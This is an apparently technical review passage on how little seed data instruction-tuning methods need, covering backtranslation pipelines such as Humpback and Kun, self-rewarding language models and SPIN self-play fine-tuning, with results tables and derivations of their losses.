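Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce Humpback with LLaMA 7B, about 3,000 Open Assistant demonstrations and C4, a free web corpus, but the selection step failed. In the first round, the seed model gave about half the passages a 5 and the rest a 4. After training on the passages with a 5, the next model gave almost everything a 5. With the filter removing almost nothing, they put Humpback's win rate at 49.19%, the same as for their own pipeline with unedited web text, compared with 61.70% for the seed data alone.

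This result suggests that 3,200 demonstrations are enough only if the base model is strong enough to become a usable judge. It isn't a clean refutation, though, because Chen and colleagues point out that C4 is probably lower in quality than ClueWeb, that some details of the original method are unclear, and that Li and colleagues may have used the 65B model to choose the data for their 7B experiments.

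Their own solution was to have a model rewrite each passage as a direct answer to its generated instruction, which brought the win rate to 65.41% with 32,000 pairs. However, they trained this rewriter on 4,000 examples from ChatGPT. In a smaller run with 8,000 pairs, a model trained only on the human seed did the rewriting, and the win rate was 56.63%, lower than with the seed alone. The human seed was enough to train a 7B model to write plausible instructions, but apparently not to edit the answers.

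Selection worked better with larger models. In *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) used 3,200 demonstrations from the same source with Llama 2 70B and Dolma, an open corpus. Selection without rewriting gave a win rate of 87.42%, close to the 88.18% they measured with Humpback's data. Rewriting without selection gave 90.52%, and using both gave 91.74%. The rewriter was Llama 2 Chat, so the human annotations used to train it also shaped the answers, and the human contribution was far more than 3,200 examples.

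One of their comparisons isolates the value of the web text. For 25,600 generated instructions, they had Llama 2 Chat either rewrite the matching web passages or answer from scratch. Training on the rewritten passages gave 90.22%, and training on the answers from scratch gave 87.58%. The passages evidently contained something the chat model didn't supply by itself.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested the instructions separately. They had Llama 2 Chat answer equal numbers of instructions from several sources, then trained a 7B model on each set. Backtranslated instructions worked better than those from Self-Instruct or Alpaca, but worse than questions users had typed into ChatGPT, even after the researchers matched those two sets for length.

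### Kun and its 26,000 Chinese seeds

*Kun* (Zheng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to Chinese with a seed of 26,000 hand-annotated demonstrations, eight times as many as the original. It fine-tuned Yi-6B, a small bilingual base model, into a backward model and a chat model, and drew passages from three Chinese corpora.

The final version of Kun grades only the generated instruction. Grading the instruction and passage together had discarded good passages that received bad instructions, and had sometimes kept a bad instruction because its passage was good. The chat model then rewrites the passage to fit any instruction that passes. This keeps more of the corpus, but the answers are no longer purely human text. The pipeline kept about 377,592 pairs, although the figure in the abstract is more than a million.

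Annotators checked 1,000 pairs from each corpus. They found about 98% of the instructions clear, and rated 66% of the answers excellent, 24% passable and 10% failures. Excellent answers made up 86% of the Wanjuan sample and 43% of the SkyPile sample. The seed was the same for both, so the difference must come mainly from the web text and how well the chat model could repair it.

More generated data brought little visible gain. On C-EVAL, a Chinese exam benchmark, scores stayed between about 72 and 74 whether the model trained on 9,000 pairs or 360,000. But one measure on a second benchmark, CMMLU, rose from about 25 to 47, with most of the increase coming after 100,000 pairs. The results for 9,000 and 100,000 pairs are identical in all four columns, which looks like a copying error. In the human comparison, the version trained on 52,000 pairs did better than those trained on more.

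The effect of the extra seeds is hard to determine because Zheng, Guo and colleagues didn't run the pipeline with fewer, and their benchmark results don't include a model trained on the 26,000 demonstrations alone.

### Backtranslation in 2025 and 2026

*AIR* (2025) extends the idea to more complex instructions, and *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses no human demonstrations. The newest pipelines still start from human material, but of a different kind.

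*HSS-Synth* (2026) generates training data for the humanities and social sciences from a "seed" of documents. A model writes an instruction for each document from a list of requirements and a persona. To check the instruction, a model answers it without the document, and the pipeline compares that answer with the original text. For the dahlia passage, "Tell me about dahlias" would probably fail, because the answer might never mention winter storage. *HSS-Synth* describes mismatched instructions as a problem that earlier work overlooked. That is slightly unfair, since Humpback's grading prompt already has a model judge whether the answer addresses the instruction, but comparing two answers is a more concrete test than asking for a score.

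*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) starts with about 18 million human queries, most of them from chat logs, search engines and forums. A small model replaces the specific parts of each query with blanks, so "How do I keep dahlias alive over the winter?" might become "How do I keep [plant] alive over the [season]?" The pipeline matches these templates to web documents, fills in the blanks and extracts an answer, at least 80% of which must be text from the document. A judge model then discards pairs that score below 4 out of 5. This leaves more than a billion pairs, enough to train a model on instructions from scratch. Models trained this way gave better answers than models trained on the same amount of ordinary web text. The real queries replace Humpback's seed as examples of what people ask. The smaller models learned to match and answer from examples labelled by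 Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions.

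## Self-rewarding models and the human rankings that teach them to judge

Humpback's graders were not trained on any examples of grading, and the first one identified fewer than one in ten of the good web pairs. Yuan and colleagues trained their model to judge before using it to grade. The model then wrote answers, graded them and was trained on the results.

The researchers fine-tuned the base model Llama 2 70B on 3,200 Open Assistant demonstrations, chosen by the same rule as Humpback's, and 1,630 judging examples. This produced M1, the first model of the series. They also trained an SFT baseline on the demonstrations alone. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 256 test prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. M1 won 30.5% of the comparisons and the baseline won 30.9%, so learning to judge hadn't made M1 noticeably worse at answering.

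### How a ranking becomes a judging example

The target output of a judging example is a short justification followed by a score out of 5. The grading prompt describes the score as a sum of five separate points:

1. The answer is relevant, even if incomplete.
2. It addresses a substantial part of the question.
3. It answers the basics in a useful way.
4. It is clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective, and is well organized and helpful.
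5. It fits the question perfectly and reflects expert knowledge.

Open Assistant's volunteers had ranked answers, but they hadn't scored them on this scale or explained their choices. So Yuan and colleagues had the SFT baseline write the justifications and scores, and kept its output when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human ranking.

Suppose the bread question from earlier has a third answer, "Knead the dough for longer", which volunteers rank between the yeast advice and "Try a different recipe". The SFT baseline grades each answer separately. Some possible outcomes are:

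| Yeast advice (ranked 1st) | "Knead the dough for longer" (2nd) | "Try a different recipe" (3rd) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 1 | Kept |
| 5 | 4 | 3 | Kept |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | Rejected |

In the first case, all three judgments can become training examples. The second case also passes because a ranking doesn't show how good each answer is in absolute terms, even though a 3 is far too high for "Try a different recipe." The filter doesn't check the justifications either, so a judgment with the right score and a bad reason can get through.

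The human part of a judging example is small. Volunteers wrote the answers and ranked them, which for three answers means picking one of six possible orders. The criteria came from the researchers' prompt, and the model wrote the reasoning.

One volunteer's reply shows how much the grading criteria matter. Asked "Who are you?", the volunteer wrote, "I am an enthusiastic human, pretending to reply as an assistant". The judging example that Yuan and colleagues print gives this 1 out of 5. The reply gets the point for relevance but loses the fourth point because its writer admits to being human. That is a reasonable lesson for an AI assistant, but the objection comes from the grading prompt, and a ranking alone could not have conveyed it.

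The SFT baseline gave a large share of the answers a 4. To make the scores less skewed, the researchers discarded some of the examples with the most common score, leaving 1,630 for training. In the held-out test set, each instruction had 2.85 ranked answers on average. If the training set was similar, its examples came from roughly 600 instructions, or more if the researchers discarded only some of the answers to each.

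### From scores to preference pairs

M1 then produces training data for its successor. A separate, fixed chat model supplies new instructions, and M1 writes four answers to each, with enough randomness that they differ. M1 also scores each answer three times, and the pipeline averages the scores because they vary between attempts.

For the question about yellowing tomato leaves, the scores might look like this:

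| Answer | Three scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |
| B | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 |
| C | 3, 4, 4 | 3.67 |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 |

Answers A and D become a preference pair, and the pipeline drops B and C. If all four answers had averaged 4.00, the instruction would have produced no pair.

DPO on 3,964 such pairs turned M1 into M2. M2 then wrote and scored its own answers to new instructions, and DPO on the resulting 6,942 pairs turned it into M3. The first round started from about 5,000 instructions and the second from about 15,000, so the share that yielded a usable pair fell from 79% to 46%. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the drop, but ties may have become more common as the answers improved. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), which builds on their method, reports that the five-point scale often produces ties and that scores drift towards the maximum during training.

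Even the pairs that remain can be very similar. For an instruction asking how to take better photos with a smartphone, M1's winning and losing answers list the same eight tips, with the sixth and seventh swapped. The main differences are that the winner names three editing apps and adds a closing paragraph.

The model needed the losing answers to improve. Yuan and colleagues tried adding only top-scoring answers to the demonstrations and repeating SFT, much as Humpback does. With 11,254 answers that scored a perfect 5, the resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%. Humpback gained from selected positive examples, but its answers came from the web and contained things the model might not have written. Here the model had written every answer itself, so it may have had little to learn from imitating the best ones.

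Instead of using a prompted score, a model can also reward itself with the log-probability it assigns to an answer, as in the convergence analysis in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026). This requires no judging examples.

### How closely the four models agree with people

Yuan and colleagues tested the judges on held-out Open Assistant rankings of about 540 answers to about 190 instructions. They used five measures, and the same judgment can score quite differently from one to another.

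Suppose people rank three answers A, B, C, and a model's scores put them in the order B, A, C. The model has two of the three pairs in the right order, so its pairwise accuracy is 67%. It fails on exact match, which requires the whole order to be right. Kendall's $\tau$ is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of disagreeing pairs, divided by the total, which gives $(2-1)/3 = 0.33$. Spearman's correlation compares each answer's position in the two rankings and gives 0.5. Both correlations run from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The fifth measure is the share of answers scored a perfect 5 by the model that people ranked first.

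| Measure | SFT baseline | M1 | M2 | M3 | Share of total gain already in M1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 65.1% | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% | 82% |
| Exact match | 10.1% | 13.1% | 14.3% | 14.3% | 71% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 39.6% | 41.5% | 44.3% | 43.2% | 53% |
| Spearman correlation | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.331 | 0.349 | 27% |
| Kendall's $\tau$ | 0.233 | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.324 | 22% |

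The SFT baseline and M1 differ only in the human-ranked judging examples, and all gains after M1 come from self-training. The human rankings account for 13.6 of the 16.6 points gained on pairwise accuracy, but only 0.026 of the 0.096 gained on Spearman correlation. Whether the human rankings or self-training contributed more to the final judge therefore depends on the metric.

Ties are the obvious suspect. With no ties, and with every pair counting equally, a pairwise accuracy of $a$ would imply

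$$\tau = a - (1 - a) = 2a - 1$$

For the SFT baseline, this gives a correlation of 0.30, not far from the reported 0.233. For M1 it gives 0.57, more than twice the reported 0.253. M1's accuracy was therefore much higher than the baseline's, but its correlation was only slightly higher. This could happen if M1 gave more tied scores and the accuracy figure left ties out or counted them as correct, but Yuan and colleagues don't say how they treated ties. More ties from M1 would also be odd, because their experiments show the SFT baseline already giving nearly everything a 4. Instructions with many answers also contribute more pairs, so they may count more in the accuracy than in the correlations, which is another possible factor.

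The exact-match rates are further evidence that ties matter here. A random order with no ties would match the human order half the time for two answers and a sixth of the time for three, or more than 20% of the time overall for a test set like this one. All four models match less often than that, even though they do better than chance on pairs. Tied scores would explain this, since a single tie prevents an exact match.

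*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports results on a similar set of 190 Open Assistant instructions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with no special training in judging, had a Spearman correlation of 0.315 with the human rankings, higher than M1's 0.279. Yet its pairwise agreement was only 62.8%, about 16 points lower than M1's. The two studies average different numbers of judgments per answer, but this mismatch probably also reflects different ways of counting agreement. In another of the paper's tests, excluding ties instead of counting them as half raised a judge's agreement with GPT-4 from 61.7% to 73.5%. That increase is nearly as large as the whole effect of Yuan and colleagues' judging examples.

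The later gains are also small for a test of this size. The rise in exact match from 13.1% to 14.3% is about two more instructions out of 190. With 500 or so pairs, a pairwise accuracy near 80% has a standard error of nearly 2 points, so steps of 1.7 and 1.3 points could be due to chance. The correlations come from the same few judgments and aren't much more reliable. Only the 13.6-point jump in the table is clearly larger than the noise, but it also depends most on how ties were counted. The safest reading is that the human rankings made M1 a better judge, by an uncertain amount, and that two rounds of self-training didn't make it worse.

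The seed of judging examples was used only to train M1, but later models kept the ability to judge. By M3, the model had trained on nearly 11,000 preference pairs, none of them about judging, and its judgments still agreed with human rankings at least as well as M1's did. Yuan and colleagues suggest that judging is a form of instruction following, so a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at judging.

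Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, found similar stability when they taught two models to compare steps in mathematical solutions. After three further rounds with no judging examples, the 7B model's accuracy had fallen from 92.8% to 92.2%, and the 72B model's was still 95.6%. The test labels came from other models, not from people. In the *Meta-Rewarding* experiments, a self-rewarding Llama-3-8B-Instruct's agreement with people fell from 63.2% to 61.5% over four rounds, too small a change to mean much on 190 instructions.

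### The same lessons on a different model

The judging examples seem to help much less when the model already follows instructions well. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Yuan and colleagues' judging data raised agreement with human rankings from 62.8% to 63.2% and Spearman correlation from 0.315 to 0.321.

One explanation is that Meta had already trained the model extensively to follow instructions, so it didn't need examples to learn how to grade. But the researchers also used a learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, about a hundred times lower than Yuan and colleagues did, so the model may not have learned much from the examples. The model is also far smaller than Llama 2 70B.

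The same experiment gives mixed evidence on whether lessons from human-written answers carry over to a model's own answers, which a self-rewarding model has to grade. On 170 pairs of model-written answers where GPT-4 had a consistent preference, the judging examples lowered agreement with GPT-4 from 56.0% to 51.5%, about what guessing would give, though the drop is only about one standard error. When the model chose the answers it considered its best and worst out of seven, agreement rose from 55.8% to 61.7%. This second result probably matters more because picking the best and worst is closer to what the training loop does.

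### Training without the judging examples

Yuan and colleagues also ran the loop from the SFT baseline, which was trained on the 3,200 demonstrations but no judging examples. The baseline was a poor source of preference pairs because it sometimes didn't give a score in the required format. When it did, the score was usually 4, and four answers that all score 4 can't form a pair.

| Round | Pairs with judging examples | Pairs without |
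|---|---|---|
| First | 3,964 | 541 |
| Second | 6,942 | 429 |

The models trained without judging examples still improved on the SFT baseline, so the demonstrations alone were enough to start the loop. But these models did worse than the ones trained with judging examples, and the gap was wider after the second round than after the first.

The gap could have grown because a better judge trains a better model, which then judges better still. It could also have grown because the models with judging examples had more training pairs, seven times as many in the first round and sixteen times as many in the second. One could separate these explanations by training M1 on a random 541 of its 3,964 pairs and comparing the result with the model that had only 541 to begin with. Yuan and colleagues didn't run this comparison.

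It is also unclear what the judging examples taught. They showed the model the output format and, because the researchers had removed many of the 4s, a range of scores. Both would produce more usable pairs even if the human rankings had contributed nothing. A control would use judgments with the same format and spread of scores, but without the filter that checks them against human rankings. If that worked about as well, the seed would matter mainly as a demonstration of how to grade, and people's preferences would matter less than the method suggests.

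M1's higher pairwise accuracy is some evidence against this, since learning a format shouldn't by itself improve the order of the scores. But the doubts about ties weaken that evidence.

The examples probably taught the model both the grading format and something about people's preferences. The format and the spread of scores probably explain most of the extra pairs. The examples can come from different sources. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), a later variant, builds them from UltraFeedback, a dataset of scored answers, instead of the Open Assistant rankings.

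### The wording of the grading prompt

Before settling on the additive prompt, Yuan and colleagues tried the one from Humpback. Its five scores are separate categories, and the model has to pick the one that fits. They gave both prompts to the SFT baseline:

| Measure | Humpback's prompt | Additive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | 26.6% | 65.1% |
| Exact match | 1.1% | 10.1% |
| Answers scored 5 that people ranked first | 23.5% | 39.6% |
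| Spearman correlation | −0.18 | 0.25 |

Changing the prompt's wording added 38.5 points of pairwise accuracy, nearly three times the gain from the 1,630 judging examples added later. With Humpback's prompt, the model tended to give higher scores to the answers people liked less. Ties might explain part of that prompt's low accuracy, but they can't explain the negative correlation.

Yuan and colleagues think the categories made grading a multiple-choice question that the model couldn't easily break into smaller ones. The additive prompt lets it decide on one point at a time and then add up the points. This seems plausible, though the two prompts differ in other ways too. Humpback's prompt was still useful in its original setting, where the seed model's picks contained about twice as many good pairs as random picks would have. Telling a decent web passage from an irrelevant one is probably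 easier than ranking several volunteers' attempts at the same question.

A few sentences the researchers wrote for the prompt improved the judge more than hundreds of human rankings did, but a count of seed examples leaves them out. The researchers also compared the prompts on the held-out rankings, so those rankings helped to choose the prompt as well as to test the judges.

### Better answers and longer ones

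The answers improved in each round, at least according to GPT-4. M2 beat M1 in 55.5% of comparisons and lost 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 in 47.7% and lost 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the opponent is GPT-4 Turbo, the results were:

| Model | Win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 2,552 |

For comparison, Llama 2 Chat 70B, which trained on more than a million human annotations, scored 13.87%. Humpback 70B scored 10.12%, almost the same as M1, although it had trained on tens of thousands of web pairs in addition to its 3,200 demonstrations. By this measure, M1's seed data was about as good as Humpback's full training set, and two rounds of self-training then doubled M1's win rate.

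It is hard to say how much of that came from length. M3's answers were more than twice as long as M1's, and these win rates are not corrected for length. Dubois and colleagues showed experimentally that length alone can have a large effect, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may have contributed to their results.

People preferred the later models too. In a blind comparison on 50 instructions, three of the researchers voted on each pair of responses. M1 beat the SFT baseline 28% of the time, and M3 66% of the time. The gains are therefore unlikely to exist only in GPT-4's judgments, but the sample is small, the voters had designed the method, and people can also be swayed by length.

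*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* traces the growth in length to the judge's preference for long answers. To counter this, the researchers treated answers with nearly equal scores as equally good, then chose the shortest answer in the top-scoring group as the winner and the longest in the bottom-scoring group as the loser. In their self-rewarding run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they applied this rule only in the fourth round, and in the first they dropped pairs whose winning answer exceeded 2,500 characters. The model's answers stayed close to 2,000 characters throughout, while its length-controlled win rate rose from 25.5% to 35.5% over the four rounds. Self-rewarding can therefore improve answers without lengthening them, though this doesn't show how much of M3's gain would remain after the same correction.

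### Why mathematics improved less

Self-training improved mathematics, coding and reasoning less than other skills. Between M1 and M3, the average MT-Bench score for these three categories rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, while the average for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10, even though they had far less room to improve. On AlpacaEval, self-training brought no clear improvement in mathematics and logical reasoning.

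Yuan and colleagues attribute the model's limited progress on reasoning to its seed data. Open Assistant's prompts contain few reasoning tasks, so the instructions generated from them also contain few, and the model gets little practice. If this explanation is right, a narrow seed can keep the generated instructions narrow in every round, because the seed instructions are reused as examples in the prompt.

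On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the SFT baseline solved 50.7% and M1 solved 60.3%, so the largest gain in mathematics came from adding the judging examples. By M3, the score had fallen to 57.7%. The judging examples contain step-by-step reasoning that ends in a number, which may have helped, but they weren't designed to teach arithmetic, and Yuan and colleagues don't explore the effect.

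Zhang and colleagues' experiments come close to a direct test of the explanation. They started from two models specialized in mathematics and used mathematical questions throughout, so a shortage of such prompts could no longer be the problem. One version of their pipeline scored whole solutions with Yuan and colleagues' additive prompt, and another compared individual steps. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematical benchmarks, before and after three rounds of self-training:

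| Model | What the model judged | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B | Individual steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B | Whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B | Individual steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

Scoring whole solutions helped the 7B model slightly and didn't help the 72B model. The 72B model's small decline comes mostly from two competitions with few questions, so it is better treated as no change. Supplying mathematical prompts didn't fix the problem.

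The judging looks like a more important cause. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade mathematical work, its scores for whole solutions agreed with human evaluation at only 0.32, compared with 0.88 when it chose between two candidate steps. The additive prompt may contribute, since none of its five points explicitly depends on whether the answer is correct. A wrong solution that is relevant, complete and neatly organized could plausibly score 4 out of 5.

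Seed prompts may still matter for a general model like Llama 2, which Zhang and colleagues didn't test. Their step-by-step version also started with much more seed data than Yuan and colleagues' model. That data included almost 29,000 worked solutions and about 4,200 judging examples, for which OpenAI's o1 had written the judgments.

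## Self-play fine-tuning against demonstrations

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) always treats the seed demonstration as the better answer in a preference pair, so it doesn't need the judge that a self-rewarding model needs to compare two answers it wrote itself. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from a model that has already been through SFT. In each round, the current model answers every prompt in the demonstration set, and training raises the probability of the demonstration relative to that answer. The newly trained model then writes the answers for the next round.

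Each round reuses the same seed demonstrations as one half of every training pair, and only the rejected answers change.

### From two players to one loss

Chen and colleagues derive the method as a game between two versions of one model. The opponent is the previous model, $\pi_t$, which writes answers. The main player is a function $f(x, y)$ that should score demonstrations higher than the opponent's answers. With $y$ for the demonstration and $y'$ for the opponent's answer to the same prompt $x$, the main player solves

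$$f_{t+1} = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\big[\ell\big(f(x,y) - f(x,y')\big)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is a loss that falls as the gap between the scores grows. The simplest choice, $\ell(z) = -z$, would reward widening the gap forever. Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss $\ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z})$, which flattens out once the gap is large.

The next opponent should write answers that get high scores from $f_{t+1}$, without moving too far from the current model in one step:

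$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[f_{t+1}(x,y)\big] - \lambda \, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_t)$$

The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The solution multiplies each answer's current probability by $e^{f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the products to sum to 1. Suppose the current model answers the bread question with the yeast advice 20% of the time and with advice about kneading 80% of the time, and $f_{t+1}$ scores the yeast advice one point higher. The share of yeast advice then rises to about 40% with $\lambda = 1$, but only to about 22% with $\lambda = 10$.

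So far this requires training two things, a scoring function and a language model. The last step merges them. Rearranging the solution gives $f_{t+1} = \lambda \log(\pi^*/\pi_t)$, apart from a constant that cancels when one answer's score is subtracted from the other's. Chen and colleagues therefore allow only scoring functions of this form, built from a language model and its predecessor. Finding the best scoring function is then the same as training a language model, and that model is already the next opponent. Substituting the form into the first formula gives the SPIN loss:

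$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPIN}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \lambda \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

With the logistic loss, SPIN's objective is the DPO loss with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. *NeMo-Aligner* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, calls the two identical. Chen and colleagues maintain that the methods are fundamentally different, and their procedures do differ. DPO needs pairs that someone has compared. SPIN labels answers by where they came from, which requires no comparison but gives the wrong label whenever the model has written the better answer. SPIN also replaces the reference model and generates new losing answers after every round, whereas DPO can finish in a single run against a fixed reference.

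### Results over four rounds

Chen and colleagues started with zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of the base model Mistral 7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on the 200,000 dialogues of UltraChat200k. They sampled 50,000 opening prompts and their answers from the same dataset. From the second round on, they also kept the previous round's pairs, which doubled the training set to 100,000 pairs without adding any demonstrations. Four rounds took about 36 hours on eight A100 GPUs.

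The main test was the average score on the six benchmarks of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Chen and colleagues number their iterations from 0, so their iterations 0 to 3 are rounds 1 to 4 here.

| Benchmark | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 26.76 | 35.10 | 35.78 | 38.06 | 38.97 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 43.73 | 49.18 | 55.17 | 54.91 | 54.90 |
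| ARC (science questions) | 60.41 | 63.40 | 65.19 | 65.96 | 65.87 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 82.85 | 84.38 | 84.96 | 85.41 | 85.54 |
| Winogrande (common sense) | 74.19 | 72.69 | 72.30 | 73.56 | 73.72 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 60.92 | 60.03 | 59.34 | 59.93 | 59.99 |
| Average | 58.14 | 60.80 | 62.12 | 62.97 | 63.16 |
| Gain over previous round | – | 2.66 | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.19 |

GSM8K and TruthfulQA accounted for more than three quarters of the total gain, while MMLU and Winogrande scores fell slightly. The MT-Bench score rose from 5.94 to 6.78 over the first three rounds.

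Chen and colleagues took the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching a limit. That may be right, but they also slowed the training by cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value for rounds 3 and 4. In round 4 they also raised $\lambda$ from 0.1 to 5, which keeps the new model much closer to the previous one. Some of the slowdown in gains must come from these settings.

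Generating fresh answers did matter. Extra passes over the first round's pairs soon stopped helping and never reached the second round's scores.

For comparison, a model trained from the same starting point with DPO, on about 62,000 preference pairs that GPT-4 had evaluated, averaged 61.31. SPIN was slightly below that after one round and above it after two. Running DPO on those pairs after the fourth SPIN round raised the average again, to 64.05 (the six scores printed for that model average 64.74). The model evidently learned something from the preference pairs that it hadn't learned from the demonstrations.

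The comparison with SFT is less settled. Chen and colleagues ran SFT on the starting model for one more pass through UltraChat200k, and its average score fell from 58.14 to 57.23. They conclude that SPIN can still improve a model with demonstrations on which more SFT no longer helps. But in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also fine-tuned a Zephyr SFT model on the full dataset, and its GSM8K score rose from 25.85 to 42.25. Its average over ten benchmarks rose from 38.56 to 42.01, whereas SPIN on 50,000 demonstrations never exceeded 41.14. Differences in the SFT settings could explain the disagreement, so it's still hard to say how much SPIN adds to well-tuned SFT.

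### The "human" answers came from OpenAI's models

Chen and colleagues describe the demonstrations as human data throughout their derivation. In describing their setup, however, they say that UltraChat200k is a selection from about 1.4 million dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo APIs. A stronger model therefore wrote most, if not all, of the preferred answers in this experiment.

In one example, the prompt asks how commuters in Southampton usually travel. The demonstration opens with "I don't have access to current data" and then names buses, as a chatbot would, not a resident. The starting model had invented exact percentages for cars, bikes and walking. After SPIN training, the model opened with a similar disclaimer and left the percentages out. Its answer was more honest, but it also imitated a chatbot's habit. The model didn't always become more cautious when it used the disclaimer.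 When asked about the economy of Horsham, the model from the third round gave the disclaimer and then quoted a growth forecast of 2.3% a year from a supposed 2019 report.

The experiment shows that a 7B model can keep learning from a fixed source that is better than itself. The loss doesn't require that source to be human, and the results don't show how well human answers would work in its place. Answers from many volunteers are probably less consistent than those from one family of models, so they could be harder for the model to match. The SPIN variants from 2025 and 2026 described below also take their demonstrations from UltraChat, so they don't show how well human answers would work either.

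### The size test and its limit

Chen and colleagues also ran the first round with 14,000, 26,000 and 50,000 demonstrations, each larger set containing the smaller ones. The leaderboard average rose with the number of demonstrations, while second and third epochs of SFT on the full dataset never added more than a point.

The starting model had already trained on all 200,000 dialogues, including the ones in the smaller sets. The test therefore measures how many demonstrations a model needs to see again, in a different kind of training, after SFT on the whole collection. It can't show how well SPIN would work if only 14,000 demonstrations existed.

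### Why the signal weakens

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target limits the model's performance, and suggest that a target that changes during training might lift that limit. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) likewise describes SPIN as imitation that produces a policy as good as the demonstrations.

To see how the signal fades, suppose the source of the demonstrations gives the yeast advice 60% of the time and the kneading advice otherwise, while the model gives the yeast advice 20% of the time.

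| Pair | Model at 20% yeast | Model at 60% yeast |
|---|---|---|
| Yeast advice preferred to kneading | 48% | 24% |
| Kneading preferred to yeast advice | 8% | 24% |
| Both answers the same | 44% | 52% |

At first, six times as many pairs favour the yeast advice as favour kneading. Once the model matches the source, the two kinds of pair are equally common and their effects cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, a model that matches the source is already at the minimum of the loss.

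Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, attribute the instability they observed in SPIN to this fading. They point out that if the two answers in a pair are identical, the loss is the same constant for every model, so every model is optimal. They are right, but long answers are almost never identical. In the example, the 48% of pairs that differ still keep the model from drifting, because moving in either direction raises the loss. Instability near the target more likely comes from noise, since each round has only one sampled answer per prompt and training can fit accidental differences.

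There is also evidence that SPIN stalls well before it reaches the target. *Dynamic Noise Preference Optimization* (Yang, Le and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to compare SPIN's answers with those in UltraChat. In each round, only about 30% of SPIN's answers were rated equal or better, whereas a model that had matched its source should reach at least half. Measured by probability, the model's answers also barely changed between rounds after the first and stayed far from the demonstrations.

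One reason may be that telling two sources apart is easier than writing like the better one. In *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tracked the size of the gradient, which determines how strongly each training step changes the model. Under SPIN, it fell quickly from near 10,000 to about 0.0001. The logistic loss is nearly flat once the gap between the two answers is wide, so training can stall while the model's answers are still worse than the demonstrations.

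The gap can also widen without the demonstrations becoming more likely, because SPIN, like DPO, rewards only the relative change in probability. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that the demonstrations became less likely during SPIN training, and the gap grew only because the model's own answers lost probability faster. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that in nearly half of the cases they examined, the model was less likely to generate the answer with the higher training reward.

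### Later repairs

In one new variant of SPIN, Yang and colleagues have a stronger model score both answers and prefer the one with the higher score, instead of always preferring the demonstration. In one of their examples, the prompt asks for a review of a recently bought garment, and the UltraChat answer is "I am incapable of purchasing clothes or reviewing them." Zephyr, after one round of SPIN, wrote a review of an imaginary blouse, which would probably win under the new rule. They also add trainable noise to the reference model's predictions for the losing answer, to keep the gap between the two answers from growing too quickly. They trained on 20,000 UltraChat examples and report that GPT-4 preferred their model's answers to the baseline's by 29.4 percentage points. Scoring both answers may let the model improve beyond the demonstrations, since they are no longer automatically treated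 as the best answers, but the stronger model is a new source of supervision.

SPACE keeps the demonstrations as the target and scores each answer separately. With equal numbers of demonstrations and generated answers, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SPACE}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(r(y)) + \log \sigma(-r(y'))\big], \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)}$$

The first term raises the demonstration's probability and the second lowers the generated answer's. If the two answers are identical and training quadruples their probability, the SPIN loss stays at 0.693, but the SPACE loss rises from 1.386 to 1.833. The SPACE loss therefore discourages the model from changing further once its answers match the demonstrations.

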